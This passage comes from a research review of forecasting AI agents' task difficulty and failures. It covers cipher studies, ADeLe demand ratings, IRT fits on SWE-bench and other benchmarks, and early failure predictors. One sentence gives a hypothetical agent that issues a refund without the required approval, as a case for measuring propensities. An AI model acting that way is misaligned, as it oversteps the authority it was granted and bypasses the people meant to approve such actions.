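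They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks, including ciphers. The probable answers were 100 sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make less probable answers, they swapped in unlikely words of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and for the least probable, they also shuffled the words. The table shows some of GPT-4's results. Pig Latin is a word game that moves the first consonants of a word to its end and adds "-ay".

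| Task | What varied | Accuracy, probable or common (%) | Accuracy, improbable or rare (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Probability of the answer | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97 | 53 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42 | 23 |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Probability of the input | 21 | 11 |

GPT-4's mistakes also fit the explanation. When asked to decode a message encoded with a rare shift of 12, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The actual message was about something that was not planned from the beginning.

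McCoy and colleagues make claims of the form "X is harder than Y", and they deliberately chose tasks on which models make many errors. Their results can therefore rank tasks by difficulty but can't give a probability of failure. If half the messages in a test had probable answers and half had the least probable ones, a predictor given only which half a message came from would have an AUROC of 0.72 for predicting GPT-4's errors. Ordinary tasks vary less, so the AUROC would probably be lower on them.

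A tester who wants to use the pattern may be able to rate the probability of the correct answer without knowing it, just from the kind of answer the task requires. An agent that has to copy serial numbers will produce less probable text than one that writes polite replies, whatever the numbers are.

### The same test on a reasoning model

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the study with o1-preview, which OpenAI released that September and had trained to reason at length before answering. Next-word prediction still seemed to influence its answers. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It made far fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but answer probability predicted them at least as well as it had predicted GPT-4's. The AUROC, calculated as before, would be 0.77.

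Task rarity had a weaker effect. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare variants, perhaps because both had become too easy. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1-preview did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. With ciphers, it handled shifts of 13 and 12 equally well when the answer was probable, but did better with the more common shift of 13 when the answer was improbable.

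Rare tasks can also take a model more work without causing more errors. When o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words, it was right 100% of the time. When it used the second letters, it was right 99.9% of the time but needed far more reasoning tokens. Token counts can therefore reveal differences in difficulty that don't show up in accuracy. They are only available after the model has attempted the task, so they can't serve as a forecast, but a tester could use them to check one.

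McCoy and colleagues suggest that models might overcome the problem by using components that don't involve probability, for example by running Python code. An agent with a code tool can decode any shift cipher with a few lines of code, however strange the message, so the pattern could disappear from this task without any change to the model. It is more likely to remain in tasks that no short program can do, such as picking out an unusual surname from a long conversation.

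*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) examines the suspected cause more directly. It gives small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and asks which of the 26 possible shifts produced them. Every shift is equally plausible, so a consistent preference for some of them must come from the model. Because random strings have no correct answer, this design can measure a preference but not the failures it causes. The cipher results for o1-preview show that the pattern persisted through one major change in training, but the strongest models of late 2026 may not have it.

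### Rating questions on 18 scales

A single property can explain only some of a model's failures. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question for 18 demands, a method they call ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Their preprint came out in March 2025, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) dates the *Nature* version to 1 April 2026.

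Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or on the Internet, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

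Each scale has a rubric that describes every level from 0 to 5+ and gives three example questions per level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l − 1) can solve a question at level l, or one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. GPT-4o reads a rubric and a question, reasons step by step, and gives a whole-number rating. It rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings.

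To draw a model's ability profile, the researchers take one scale at a time. At each level, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. A question that needs level 2 arithmetic and level 5 medical knowledge therefore doesn't count towards the arithmetic curve. They calculate how often the model succeeds at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences, so we should expect it to solve most level 3 questions and fewer than half at level 5. Unlike an ability estimated with item response theory, this value depends only on the model's own results.

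The forecasts come from an assessor, a separate program trained on the questions' 19 ratings and one model's past successes and failures. The assessor is a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees. One tree might split the questions by whether their logical reasoning rating is above 3, then by whether their volume rating is above 2, and estimate the chance of success for each group. The assessor doesn't use the ability profile, which helps people understand why a model is likely to fail.

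### An agent task on three of the scales

In an example with invented ratings and abilities, an office agent must read 40 supplier contracts, find every clause that allows price rises above inflation, and add up the extra cost for this year. If the task's demand on a scale is d and the agent's ability is a, we assume the agent's chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(1.5(d − a))) when that demand is the only obstacle.

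| Scale | Demand | Ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | 4 | 3.2 | 23% |
| Knowledge of applied sciences (includes law and business) | 3 | 4.1 | 84% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4.5 | 98% |

The agent will probably fail. Judging by the table, it can do the sums and understand the contracts but is likely to overlook a clause. A manager might therefore give it five contracts at a time. If that lowers the attention demand to 2, the chance of success rises to 86% per batch. But all eight batches have to be right, and if errors are independent, the chance of that is only about 30%. Zhou and colleagues include the volume scale partly because many easy steps can add up to a hard task.

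These ratings depend only on the text of the request. If half the contracts were scans that the agent couldn't open, none of the three scales would show it. They also wouldn't have shown that one agent lacked software, which made it fail every GAIA task with a spreadsheet.

### Accuracy on familiar and new benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested the assessor on 15 models, from the early Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. They compared it with two assessors that use the text of the question instead of the ratings. One averages the text's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode the words' meanings. The other is Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives each assessor's AUROC, averaged over the 15 models and weighted toward the more accurate ones.

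| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model, but their assessor trained in 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned model took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ratings did better on new material, and their predicted probabilities were also more accurate. On new benchmarks, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 3.7 percentage points for the ratings and 12.1 for the fine-tuned model.

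The word embeddings did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of only 0.398 for GPT-4o. Words associated with failure on familiar benchmarks were apparently associated with success on others, so resemblance to past failures was misleading. The test itself may explain part of this result, because leaving out a hard benchmark makes the remaining questions easier on average, which raises the assessor's predictions of success on the benchmark it hasn't seen.

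On new benchmarks, the demand ratings predict the performance of reasoning models less well than the averages suggest. For GPT-4o, the ratings' AUROC fell only from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710, close to the fine-tuned Llama's 0.704. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to gaps in the training data, including too few questions hard enough for the best models.

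A high AUROC also doesn't prove that an assessor can pick out the hard questions within a benchmark. Microsoft's research summary *ADeLe* notes that one model can score above 90% on undemanding tests and below 15% on demanding ones. Suppose a model scores 90% on one benchmark and 15% on another of the same size. A predictor given only each question's benchmark would have an AUROC of 0.88. The main results don't show how much of the assessor's score comes from differences between benchmarks. Recognizing that a whole benchmark will be hard is useful, but someone choosing between similar office tasks needs to predict which of those tasks are harder.

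Microsoft also reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This figure seems to come from the preprint's AUROCs, which were 0.882 and 0.870 on familiar tasks but 0.852 and 0.843 on new ones. An AUROC is also not the percentage of predictions that are correct.

### Ratings made by a model

GPT-4o may overlook the same difficulties as the models it helps to assess. Five of the paper's authors checked its ratings by rating a sample of 50 questions per scale themselves, with three people rating each question, and settling their larger disagreements through discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 usually counts as good. But on a six-level scale, two raters who always differed by one level would still score about 0.83, so small disagreements may be common.

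The researchers also used GPT-4o to filter the questions, removing those whose official answers it rated as surely wrong and those it rated as very subjective or ambiguous. A person who checked 50 of the supposedly wrong answers agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and couldn't tell on 62%. If GPT-4o rated some correct answers as surely wrong, this step removed questions that would have revealed its errors.

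GPT-4o was the easiest of the 15 models to predict, as we would expect if its ratings partly reflect its own weaknesses. However, Llama 3.1 405B was almost as predictable, so this overlap can't explain most of the result. A better test would be to have a model from another company rate the same questions. If the forecasts for GPT-4o then got worse while those for other models stayed the same, the original ratings probably reflected some of GPT-4o's weaknesses.

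Even a perfect rater could miss some failures, because the levels describe what is hard for people. The Alice problems involve a small family and a single addition, so they would probably get low ratings for logic and arithmetic, but GPT-4 almost always failed some versions. Similarly, a shuffled sentence requires the same letter shifts as an ordinary one. The atypicality scale might reflect how unusual the sentence is, but no scale directly measures the probability of the answer.

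The levels are also only loosely tied to human results. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) recalibrates them using questions with recorded human success rates. A question's level is −log_B(p), where p is the estimated share of the world's population that would solve it and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that 1% of people can solve is at level 2. But the people who took the tests don't represent the world's population, and the adjustment for this again relies on a language model.

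### Which patterns last, and for which systems

General demands may stay useful for predicting difficulty longer than particular failures do, because a newer model can still fail at a higher level of the same scale. In the profiles for the 15 models, those without long reasoning mostly stopped succeeding around level 4 on questions that depend on identifying relevant information, while reasoning models sometimes succeeded above level 5. This fits o1-preview's smaller losses from irrelevant clauses. Knowledge depended more on model size. A tester can therefore keep the questions' ratings when a new model comes out, but has to run that model on the questions and train a new assessor.

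Microsoft reports the same general pattern for GPT-5, released in 2025, which reasons better than standard models but performs worse as demands increase. This is weak evidence for forecasting, because we can infer little from an average decline about which individual tasks will fail. The questions may also become too easy, since an assessor has few failures to learn from if a new model solves nearly all of them. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, from 5 to 10+, for questions now rated 5+, but these would help only if much harder questions were available.

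In a 2026 post, the ADeLe Team acknowledges that ADeLe's first version predates much stronger models and agents. All of that version's questions are text, mostly from examinations, science and mathematics, and few require a model to act and respond to what happens. The team compares its volume scale with measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, of how long people take to complete tasks such as programming. The team argues that a task's length alone is less predictive than several demands combined. But its evidence comes from written questions, and length may matter more for an agent, which can make a mistake at every step.

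An agent may also fail because of its tendencies, even when it is capable of the task. An agent that understands a refund policy perfectly might still issue a refund without asking for the required approval. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring such propensities alongside capabilities. The original rubrics don't cover propensities.

The records needed to test demand ratings on agents already exist. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses the results of 497 agents on 17 benchmarks, together with descriptions of each task, its environment and the available actions. A researcher could rate those descriptions on the 18 scales, train an assessor on some of the benchmarks, and test it on the others. The researcher should compare the assessor with a predictor that uses only the volume rating, and report AUROC within each benchmark as well as across them.

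## Estimating difficulty before an agent attempts a task

The share of agents that fail a task is a natural measure of its difficulty, but it depends on which agents tried. An easy task attempted by weak agents can have the same failure rate as a hard task attempted by strong ones. Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, accounts for this by estimating the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. Researchers can then look for features that difficult tasks have in common and use those features to estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent has attempted.

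### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest version of IRT, the one-parameter model, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β. The chance that the agent solves the task is

P(success) = σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. An agent with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance on a task of difficulty −1, 73% at difficulty 0 and 27% at difficulty 2. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so researchers fix the scale by setting the average ability to 0.

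A program estimates the abilities and difficulties from a table of past results, with a row for each agent, a column for each task, and a 1 or a 0 for success or failure. It starts from rough guesses and adjusts them all until the recorded results are as probable as possible. At the best fit, the expected number of successes on each task equals the actual number. Suppose three agents have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and two of them solve a task. A difficulty of −0.8 gives them chances of 45%, 69% and 86%, which add up to two successes. If only one agent had solved the task, the task's difficulty would be 0.8.

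Gaps in the table do little harm, because the model accounts for which agents attempted each task. If all the agents that tried a task had an ability of 2 and half of them solved it, its difficulty is 2. If they all had an ability of −1 instead, the same success rate would give a difficulty of −1. When every agent failed a task, no finite difficulty fits best, because raising it always makes the failures a little more probable. Researchers usually assume that extreme values are unlikely, which gives a finite estimate that is partly a guess. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) dropped such tasks from one benchmark because the estimates were unreliable.

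The crossed model for separating weakness from chance had terms for models, questions, wordings and their combinations. One-parameter IRT has terms only for the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, so it can't represent one agent's particular trouble with a task or its wording.

The one-parameter model therefore assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent. Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) tested this assumption in *DARE* using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports that agents must resolve by changing the code. They divided 125 agents into groups and calculated each task's failure rate in each group. The rank correlation of these rates, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.81 between agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, 0.89 between weaker and stronger agents, and 0.92 between earlier and later submissions. On this benchmark, the tasks that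 were hard for earlier agents were mostly also hard for newer ones, even though the newer agents failed fewer of them.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The common alternative to IRT is to measure difficulty by the time a person would need to complete the task. METR recorded or estimated that time for 170 tasks, based on people who know the field but haven't seen the task before. Minutes are easier to interpret than points on an IRT scale, but timing people is expensive.

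Liu and colleagues related task difficulty to the time people need. Their two-parameter model gives an agent's chance of success as σ(a(θ − β)), where θ is the agent's ability, β is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance of success is 73% if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2. On METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time rose roughly in a straight line with difficulty, and the line explained 81% of the variation. Each unit of difficulty multiplied the time by 2.26, so a task three units harder than a ten-minute one would take a person almost two hours.

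The link was weaker elsewhere. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, times inferred from the models' results were usually within a factor of two of the recorded human times, but explained only 45% of the variation. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer inferred human times from IRT difficulty for 1,676 tasks and found a rank correlation of about 0.42 with the actual times. METR's tasks range from single steps on a computer to long research projects, and this range makes a strong correlation easier to obtain.

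Liu and colleagues also estimated times from results, whereas forecasting requires predicting results from times. Nobody has timed a new task, so the forecaster has to estimate how long it would take a person. When Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated human times from the Cybench task descriptions, they ordered the tasks roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times.

### Forecasts for new coding tasks

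In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted IRT difficulty from the tasks themselves. They used public results from four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Pro, which has harder software problems; Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has command-line tasks; and GSO, in which an agent has to speed up a program to at least 95% of the speed an expert achieved.

They first fitted the one-parameter model to the results, then described each task with 15 ratings, similar to ADeLe's demand ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 provided 12, including how much specialized knowledge the task needs, how precisely the request describes the error, and how complex the solution is. GPT-5.4 explored the code and provided the other three, including how widely the necessary changes are spread. They then used linear regression to estimate how much each rating contributes to difficulty.

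Suppose, for example, that a task's difficulty is 0.6 times the rated complexity of its solution, plus 0.4 times the rated complexity of finding the cause, minus 3. A new task with ratings of 4 and 3 has a predicted difficulty of 0.6, and an agent with an ability of 1 has a 60% chance of solving it.

The forecast also needs the agent's ability, which Ge and colleagues split into two parts:

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β)

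If a model contributes 1.2, its scaffold 0.5, and the task has a difficulty of 0.9, the chance of success is 69%. A scaffold that contributes 1.3 raises it to 83%. Scoring models and scaffolds separately lets researchers combine results from several benchmarks, which seldom include the same agents but often include the same models. It also lets them forecast how a known model will perform with a known scaffold when the two haven't been paired before. On SWE-bench Verified tasks that other agents had already attempted, such forecasts had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for a predictor that used only each task's average success rate.

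Before a new pairing of model and scaffold had attempted any tasks, the estimate of its ability was off by 0.79 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 69%. Estimating ability from randomly chosen tasks took about ten attempts to reach the same accuracy. The method can't handle a model or scaffold that is missing from the data. It also assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, which Ge and colleagues warn may stop being true as more companies train models together with specialized scaffolds.

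### Information that a real task lacks

A benchmark task comes with tests that check the agent's work and often with a reference solution written by a person. Ge and colleagues measured how much each kind of information improves the forecast. The table gives the AUROC on tasks left out of the training data, and each row adds one kind of information to those above it. The baseline uses only each agent's average success rate, so it treats all tasks alike.

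| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + the existing code and environment | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| IRT fitted to all results, including the new tasks | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

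Before an agent starts a real job, the user has only the first two kinds of information, the request and the files. No one has written the solution yet, and tests for the finished work seldom exist. The realistic AUROC for SWE-bench Verified is therefore about 0.80, rather than 0.84 or 0.85.

The request and the code provide about 60% of the full improvement over the baseline on SWE-bench Verified, more than 80% on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, and none on GSO. A request to make a function faster may look the same whether the answer is a one-line change or a complete redesign, and only the expert's solution shows which it was. The Terminal-Bench figure may be slightly too high, because the information given to Claude Opus 4.6 included the benchmark's own label of "easy", "medium" or "hard".

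Lee and colleagues found a larger gap between how well the request and the solution predict difficulty. They predicted the share of agents that fail a task from 151 features that a program can calculate, grouped by what they describe. Features of the reference solution, such as how many functions it changes, were the most informative. Their contribution to the prediction had a correlation of 0.41 with the actual failure rate, compared with 0.34 for features of the tests and 0.05 for features of the bug report's text.

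The text may have looked much less useful in the second study because the two studies described it differently. Lee and colleagues measured features such as the report's length, its readability and the error messages it contained, but a short, readable report can describe a very difficult bug. In the other study, Claude Opus 4.6 rated the report based on its meaning, for example how much reasoning the problem would take.

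Forecasts were worse for a benchmark that the training data didn't include. When Ge and colleagues trained the predictor on three benchmarks and tested it on the fourth, the ratings gave an AUROC of 0.70 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 for GSO, even with the solutions and tests available. The baselines were 0.57 and 0.64. A company that gives an agent a new kind of work similarly has no results from that work to train on until it collects some.

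### How a forecast that ignores the task scores 0.715

The baseline in the table reaches an AUROC of about 0.7 without distinguishing between tasks, because the AUROC is calculated across attempts by different agents. Suppose a strong agent solves 80 of 100 tasks and a weak agent solves 20, and a predictor gives every task the same difficulty. It rates all of the strong agent's attempts as more likely to succeed than any of the weak agent's. If we draw one success and one failure at random, there is a 64% chance that the success came from the strong agent and the failure from the weak one, and the predictor ranks these pairs correctly. In another 32% of pairs, both attempts came from the same agent, so they tie and count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. But this predictor can't help a user who has only one of the agents decide which tasks to give it.

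Krsteski and Meyer demonstrated the problem on real data. They collected the results of 497 agents, built from 216 models released between 2023 and 2026, on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover programming, mathematics, web browsing, cybersecurity, office work and other areas. They fitted a one-parameter model to the results, then replaced its difficulty estimates with deliberately poor ones.

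| Difficulty given to each task | AUROC | Pairs of tasks in the right order, within a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted from the results themselves | 0.937 | 100% |
| The average for its benchmark | 0.806 | none, all tied |
| The same for every task | 0.715 | none, all tied |
| Fitted difficulties, shuffled at random | 0.610 | 50% |

This doesn't undermine Ge and colleagues' main conclusion, since they compared their forecasts with a baseline that had the same advantage. But their 0.845 should be compared with 0.718, not 0.5. Calculating a separate AUROC for each agent, as was done for the ADeLe assessors, would avoid the problem. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also concerns a single agent, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. According to Lee and colleagues, it reports an AUROC of 0.863 for predicting whether the agent ever solved a task. That forecast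 also used features of the reference solution.

### Entropy and the ranking of tasks

Krsteski and Meyer predicted only how a task ranks within its own benchmark, so differences between agents and between benchmarks did not inflate their results. Their forecasts used no reference solutions, which makes them closer to the forecasts a user could make for a new task.

Their most distinctive feature is entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads descriptions of the task, its environment and the available actions, and writes out how it would reason about the task. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, then reads the same descriptions and the reasoning. At each position in the reasoning, it gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), and the entropy is

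H = −Σ_v p(v) ln p(v)

If one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. If all four are equally likely, at 0.25 each, it is 1.39. Perplexity measures how surprising the actual text is, whereas entropy measures how many continuations seemed plausible beforehand. High entropy may mean that there were several reasonable ways to proceed and no obvious best one, as we might expect on a hard task.

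A regression predicts difficulty from a summary of these values, including their average and how they change during the reasoning. The largest feature set adds entropy from four more models, the differences between the five models' values, the structure of the task description and information about the benchmark. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty.

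| Features | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Entropy was the best single kind of feature, but its correlation of 0.193 is weak. Even the full set of features leaves most of the differences in difficulty unexplained. In a further comparison with slightly different settings, the full set had a correlation of 0.454 on familiar benchmarks and 0.277 on unseen ones. It ordered 68% of pairs of tasks correctly on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlations for unseen benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.26, about as large as their average, so the forecast was probably useless on some benchmarks.

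Lee and colleagues achieved higher correlations, from 0.48 to 0.62, on four parts of the data that they left out of training. But their features included the reference solution, and three of the four parts came from SWE-bench, so those three contained the same kind of task and some of the same software projects. The correlation was lowest on the fourth part, a collection of more recent bug reports. The predicted failure rates could also be inaccurate even when the ranking was good. On SWE-bench Verified, where the ranking was best, the predicted failure rate was off by 25 percentage points on average, even after Lee and colleagues adjusted the scale using two agents' results on that benchmark.

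These forecasts are attractive because they take much less compute than running the agent repeatedly. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that measuring the difficulty of 100 tasks with ten attempts each takes about 100 million tokens, while calculating the tasks' features takes about 4 million. Watching an agent's first steps may give better information, but the agent has to start the task first.

### Tasks that look harder or easier than they are

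IRT estimates a task's difficulty from agents' results, so the estimate reflects everything that affected those results. A task can get a high estimate because the work is hard, because the agent didn't receive information it needed, or because the grading software rejects correct answers. It can get a low estimate because the work is easy or because the models saw the solution in training.

Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking for such tasks by subtracting a task's predicted difficulty from its actual difficulty, both measured in standard deviations from the benchmark's average. They give two examples from SWE-bench Verified, both involving the web framework Django. OpenAI had audited both tasks and found that one lacked necessary information, and it had discussed the other as a case of contamination.

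| Task | Problem | Success rate | Actual difficulty | Predicted difficulty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-14725 | missing information | 9.0% | 1.46 | 0.05 | +1.41 |
| django-11451 | contamination | 71.8% | −0.51 | 0.05 | −0.56 |

Both differences have the expected sign, but the two tasks had the same, almost average forecast difficulty, so sorting them by success rate would have worked just as well. A difficulty of −0.51 isn't unusual, since about 30% of tasks would be at least that easy if difficulties followed a normal distribution. Because the forecasts are weak, large differences will often come from sound tasks with inaccurate forecasts. The method can produce a list of tasks for a person to check, but two chosen examples don't show how many of those tasks would be faulty.

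Faults are common enough to make checking worthwhile. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that agents often failed and found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of them. A predictor trained to recognize the benchmark's hardest tasks is therefore partly learning to recognize faulty ones. These faults may also help explain why including the tests improved Ge and colleagues' forecasts so much on this benchmark, since a rater who sees the tests can notice requirements that are missing from the request. Knowing about such requirements would not help predict the difficulty of a real job with no hidden tests.

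Faults in the airline tasks of τ-bench greatly distort agents' scores. If the stored target for the booking database is wrong, for example, an agent that correctly follows the airline's policy fails every time. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 tasks, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) counts 25 faulty ones: nine with inconsistent policies, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with errors in the database or the grading. On average, agents solved 20.8% of the full set in all five of five attempts, and 40.0% of the corrected set. If the corrected set consists of the 25 sound tasks, the average on the faulty ones was only 1.6%. IRT would rate the faulty tasks as extremely difficult, and a forecast that an agent will fail them would usually be right about the benchmark but would not show how well the agent handles airline customers.

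Grading can also make a task look too easy. *Veritas* (2026) examines the newer τ²-bench, where the reference solutions to 24 airline tasks make no change to the database, perhaps because the agent should refuse the request. In 23 of them, the grader checks only the database, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. These aren't the 24 tasks that Rabanser and colleagues excluded. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, the reference solutions failed the tests for 22 of 66 tasks in the environment that *Veritas* used. Running the reference solution is a simple way to find such tasks, and can distinguish some impossible tasks from very hard ones, which agents' results alone can't do.

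Even correct grading can be so strict that it determines how hard a task is. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from 30 benchmarks, points out that agents can pass many of a task's checks and still have success rates near zero when the task requires passing all of them. One legal benchmark in the collection has about 60 checks per task. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each check would complete fewer than 5% of the tasks. A law firm might still find the agent's work very useful if it could correct three small omissions in a contract.

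### Disagreement across wordings as a predictor

No published study appears to have used disagreement across paraphrases as a feature for predicting how difficult tasks are for agents. Krsteski and Meyer's largest feature set includes a measure of disagreement, but it compares different models given the same text, not one model's responses to different wordings.

Running an agent on every paraphrase would use as many tokens as measuring its failures directly, but a model could write only a plan for each of five paraphrases. It should also write five plans for the original wording, because plans can differ by chance. The new feature would be how much more the plans differ between wordings than between repeated attempts at the same wording. If each of the ten plans took as many tokens as the existing features, 100 tasks would take about 40 million tokens, compared with 100 million for running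 the agents. The experiment would succeed if the feature raised the share of correctly ordered pairs on unseen benchmarks above the 60% that is possible without it.

The improvement will probably be small, because entropy already measures a model's uncertainty about how to proceed, and the same uncertainty may make plans change with the wording. A plan also can't show that a tool will fail or that a file is missing. Disagreement is most likely to help with requests open to more than one reading, such as the τ-bench tasks with ambiguous instructions.

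## What a difficulty estimate can decide

A difficulty estimate can help a user decide whether to give a task to an agent, but it can't show whether a run already under way is failing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once.

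Suppose a predictor gives each run its task's failure rate as a risk score, 0.1 for django-10914 and 0.9 for django-10973. The 20 runs include ten failures and ten successes, which form 100 failure-success pairs. In 81 pairs, the agent failed django-10973 and solved django-10914, so the predictor ranks the two runs correctly. In one pair, the reverse happened, so the predictor ranks them incorrectly. The remaining 18 pairs compare two runs of the same task, which tie and count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

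This predictor would help someone choose which task to give the agent, but it would not help them decide whether to stop the agent partway through its fifth attempt at django-10973.

### Predicting which run will fail

Researchers usually test failure predictors on pooled runs from many tasks, and often report AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94. To find out how much of this performance comes from differences between tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed four collections of repeated attempts.

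| Models | Tasks | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three Llama 3 models | 3,591 coding tasks | 80,036 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 coding tasks | 67,074 |
| 17 models | 134 tasks in ten domains | 6,834 |
| Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B | 500 coding tasks, ten attempts per model | 10,000 |

In every collection, more than 99.93% of the pairs were of runs on different tasks or by different models. We should expect this in any large test. With 500 tasks, half like django-10914 and half like django-10973, only 4,500 of 6.25 million pairs would be of runs on the same task. An AUROC over all runs therefore barely measures how well a predictor distinguishes a failing run from a successful one on the same task.

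The within-task AUROC measures this directly by comparing only runs of the same task by the same model. The table gives both scores for the Llama 3 models. A turn is one round of the agent's loop. The predictors in the last four rows use features such as errors, repeated actions and message length.

| Information used | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, within task |
|---|---|---|
| The model's failure rate on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
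| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Other early predictors were no better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. EarlyEval, a published system, reached an AUROC of 0.72 across all of Qwen3-Coder's runs before the agent had acted, when attempts at the same task could not yet be told apart. After one step, its within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of Laguna and Qwen3.6 averaged a within-task AUROC of 0.51. For these classifiers, the Laguna data ruled out an early within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal.

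Failing runs were easier to recognize later on and in weaker models. Among the 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Such monitors may therefore work worst on the most capable agents, although the models also differed in other ways.

### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two kinds of information by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each step, a policy chose a task, and the replay drew one of that task's recorded runs and subtracted the tokens that run had used from the budget. The aim was to solve as many different tasks as possible.

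With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved an average of 53.0 tasks when the policy took them in turn. It solved 166.6 when the policy started with the tasks that had the highest estimated chance of success per token, based on another model's success rates. Using Qwen3.6's own success rates would have raised this only to 172.9. Some of the gain came from using each task's average token use, which the replay took from Qwen3.6's complete records and a user wouldn't know in advance. The policy also gained by leaving hard tasks until last, which suits a user with many interchangeable tasks but not one who needs a particular bug fixed.

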